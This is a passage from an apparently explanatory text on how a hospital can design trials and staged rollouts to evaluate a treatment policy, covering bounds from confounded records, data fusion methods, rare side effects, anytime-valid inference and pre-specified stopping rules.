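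The answer is different if the hospital wants to compare treating everyone with treating no one. The interval is then 100 points wide, each experiment has a potency of 50 points, and the two together have a potency of 100.

Maringgele and Etesami use the example of the probability that a patient would recover with treatment but not without it. The interval for this probability is initially 60 percentage points wide. Either treating a random sample of patients or withholding treatment from one guarantees a width of at most 50 points, and doing both guarantees at most 40. Even a complete trial may leave a wide interval, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment.

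Finding the best set of experiments within a budget is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Seven yes-or-no variables allow 16,384 single experiments. Maringgele and Etesami therefore use a diagram of which variables influence which to rule out experiments that cannot help. In their tests, two checks based on the diagram removed 50% to 88% of the candidates on average, without computing any intervals. Their method can also treat an assumption, such as "the drug never harms anyone", as a candidate with its own cost, so an analyst can compare what it contributes with what a trial would.

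Potency is a cautious measure, because a potency of zero means only that some possible result would leave the interval unchanged. Another result might narrow it a great deal. A narrower interval also does not always help with the decision. If the interval shrank from (−5, +17.5) to (−4, +12), the sign would still be uncertain and the largest loss would fall by less than half, so the hospital would face much the same choice. A hospital should therefore also ask which results would change what it does.

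### Combining a trial with the records

The logs are still useful once a trial begins, but simply pooling them with the trial data is dangerous. In the small trial above, the estimated gain was 2.8 points with a standard error of 5, while the logs gave 10 points with a standard error of 1.5. Weighting each estimate by its precision gives the logs 92% of the weight, so the randomised evidence has almost no influence on the combined estimate of 9.4 points, which has a lower confidence bound of 7.0.

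*Introducing the b-value* (2026) calculates how much bias in the observational estimate would overturn a conclusion drawn from the combined estimate. For our pooled estimate, the bound reaches zero if the logs overstate the gain by 7.7 points. At Γ = 2 they could overstate it by 15 points, so the conclusion would not be safe.

A better method uses the logs only to reduce noise. The hospital trains a model on the logs to predict recovery from the chart, then subtracts the prediction from each trial patient's outcome. Random assignment makes the charts in the two arms alike on average, so errors in the predictions cancel when we compare the arms. Confounding in the logs can make the predictions less useful, but it can't bias the result. If the predictions account for a fifth of the variation in outcomes, the trial needs about a fifth fewer patients. *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment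 Effect Estimation* (2026) develops methods with this property for average effects and for effects in different kinds of patient. In our example all the charts are alike, so the method wouldn't reduce the noise.

*Cross-Validated Causal Inference* (2025) gives the logs more influence when they agree with the trial. It repeatedly holds back some trial data and chooses the weight on the logs that best predicts the held-back data. This saves more data than the noise-reducing method but offers less protection, because a small trial may not detect a moderate bias in the logs.

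The logs can also guide the choice of patients. *R-Design*, a method in *Observationally Informed Adaptive Causal Experimental Design* (2026), starts from a model trained on confounded data and uses the experiment to learn where that model is wrong, instead of learning every outcome from scratch. This makes sense if the confounding follows a simple pattern even though the outcomes don't. If doctors never gave a treatment to certain patients, the logs offer no such starting point for them. *Feasible Fusion* (2026) points out that neither reweighting nor a larger sample can make up for the missing data, so a trial has to include those patients.

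In *Learning What to Learn*, Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2025) consider a planner who can run experiments on only some components of a policy's effect and must take the rest from outside evidence that may be biased. They divide each design's variance by the smallest achievable variance, and its worst-case bias by the smallest achievable worst-case bias, then choose the design whose larger ratio is smallest. The planner doesn't have to guess how biased the outside evidence is, because the comparison covers every possible level of bias.

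Their application concerns cash transfers and schooling in Kenya, with outside evidence from a Mexican programme. Their design used a much smaller sample to reach the same accuracy as the standard design, which minimises variance alone. The method would be more useful to a hospital that can run a trial on only one of several wards, and must rely on logs for the others, than to one that can randomise the whole decision.

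### Rare harms and staged rollout

A trial with 300 treated patients gives little information about rare side effects. If none of them has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. A reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing in the trial. The hospital would have to treat about 3,000 additional patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

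Half of the hospital's patients already receive this drug, so the logs may show reactions that a small trial would miss. But doctors may have withheld the drug from the patients most likely to react badly.

A *staged rollout* limits the number of patients at risk while evidence accumulates. The hospital could start with the targeted trial, then extend the policy to more of the patients who would go untreated, keeping a randomised group under usual care at each stage. A hospital that splits its patients under minimax regret already does something similar.

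A small comparison group could reveal a large harm but not a slow decline. If 10% of 1,000 patients a year stay under usual care, the estimated gain has a standard error of about 5 percentage points after one year and 2.3 after five. Keeping more patients under usual care would give a faster answer, but fewer patients would recover if the policy works.

*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) studies a similar trade-off for recommendation services. If a company knows nothing about the policies it will later evaluate or how users will respond, giving every action the same probability is the safest design. If it knows more, it should give more probability to actions that the future policy is likely to choose and that often succeed. In one simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 records from such a design were as informative as 100,000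 from uniform randomisation. But concentrating the probability too much leaves out actions that a later policy may take. A hospital that expects to test other policies should therefore keep some randomness in every decision where doctors consider both options acceptable.

### Looking at the results more than once

The hospital will want to check the results during a rollout and stop if the policy is clearly good or harmful. As with repeated tests on logged data, each check adds a chance of error. If the hospital applies a one-sided 5% test after each of five equal batches and deploys as soon as one succeeds, a policy with no benefit has about a 13% chance of passing. A Bonferroni correction would allow a 1% error rate at each check. The targeted trial would then need about 490 patients per arm instead of 300 to keep an 80% chance of success at the last check, although it would often stop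 earlier.

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, all contain the true value, however often the analyst checks them. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) uses these sequences to compare several policies. The analyst can drop a policy at any time if its upper bound is below another's lower bound, and can stop when one policy remains. The number of records needed grows only slowly with the number of policies, but roughly quadruples when the gap between the best two halves.

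The guarantee requires that assignment probabilities are known and that policy values stay constant over time. A randomised rollout provides the probabilities, which ordinary hospital charts do not. But randomising can't ensure that policy values stay constant, because patients in winter may differ from those in summer.

Some trials also change the assignment probabilities as they go, giving fewer patients the treatment that seems worse. Ordinary estimates can then be biased, and their intervals too narrow. Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, avoid this by repeatedly learning a policy from the patients so far and testing it on the next ones. This gives a confidence interval for how much the best policy in a chosen set improves on a baseline. The policy is worth building if the lower end of the interval is well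 above the cost of deployment, and not worth building if the upper end is below that cost. They reanalysed an experiment on job assistance in Jordan and got more cautious estimates than the original study, but confirmed that tailoring the assistance helped Syrian refugees.

Their interval is valid in large samples at the end of an experiment, so it does not replace a confidence sequence when results are checked repeatedly. The baseline is also a rule with known probabilities, such as giving everyone the control treatment. Our hospital could still make its doctors the baseline by including "leave it to the doctor" among the options it assigns at random.

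Whichever method the hospital uses, it should write down the stopping rules before the first patient enters. For the targeted trial, they might be:

- Deploy if the lower confidence bound on the gain exceeds the decision margin.
- Stop and return to current practice if the upper bound falls below zero.
- Pause if the number of serious reactions passes a stated limit, even if recoveries are increasing.
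- End after 490 patients per arm, and name in advance the criterion that will decide if the interval still includes the margin.

The last rule prevents people from continuing a trial with an unclear result until it gives the answer they want. The rule must specify the criterion because requiring a positive lower bound and minimising the largest regret can lead to different decisions, as with the identified interval.
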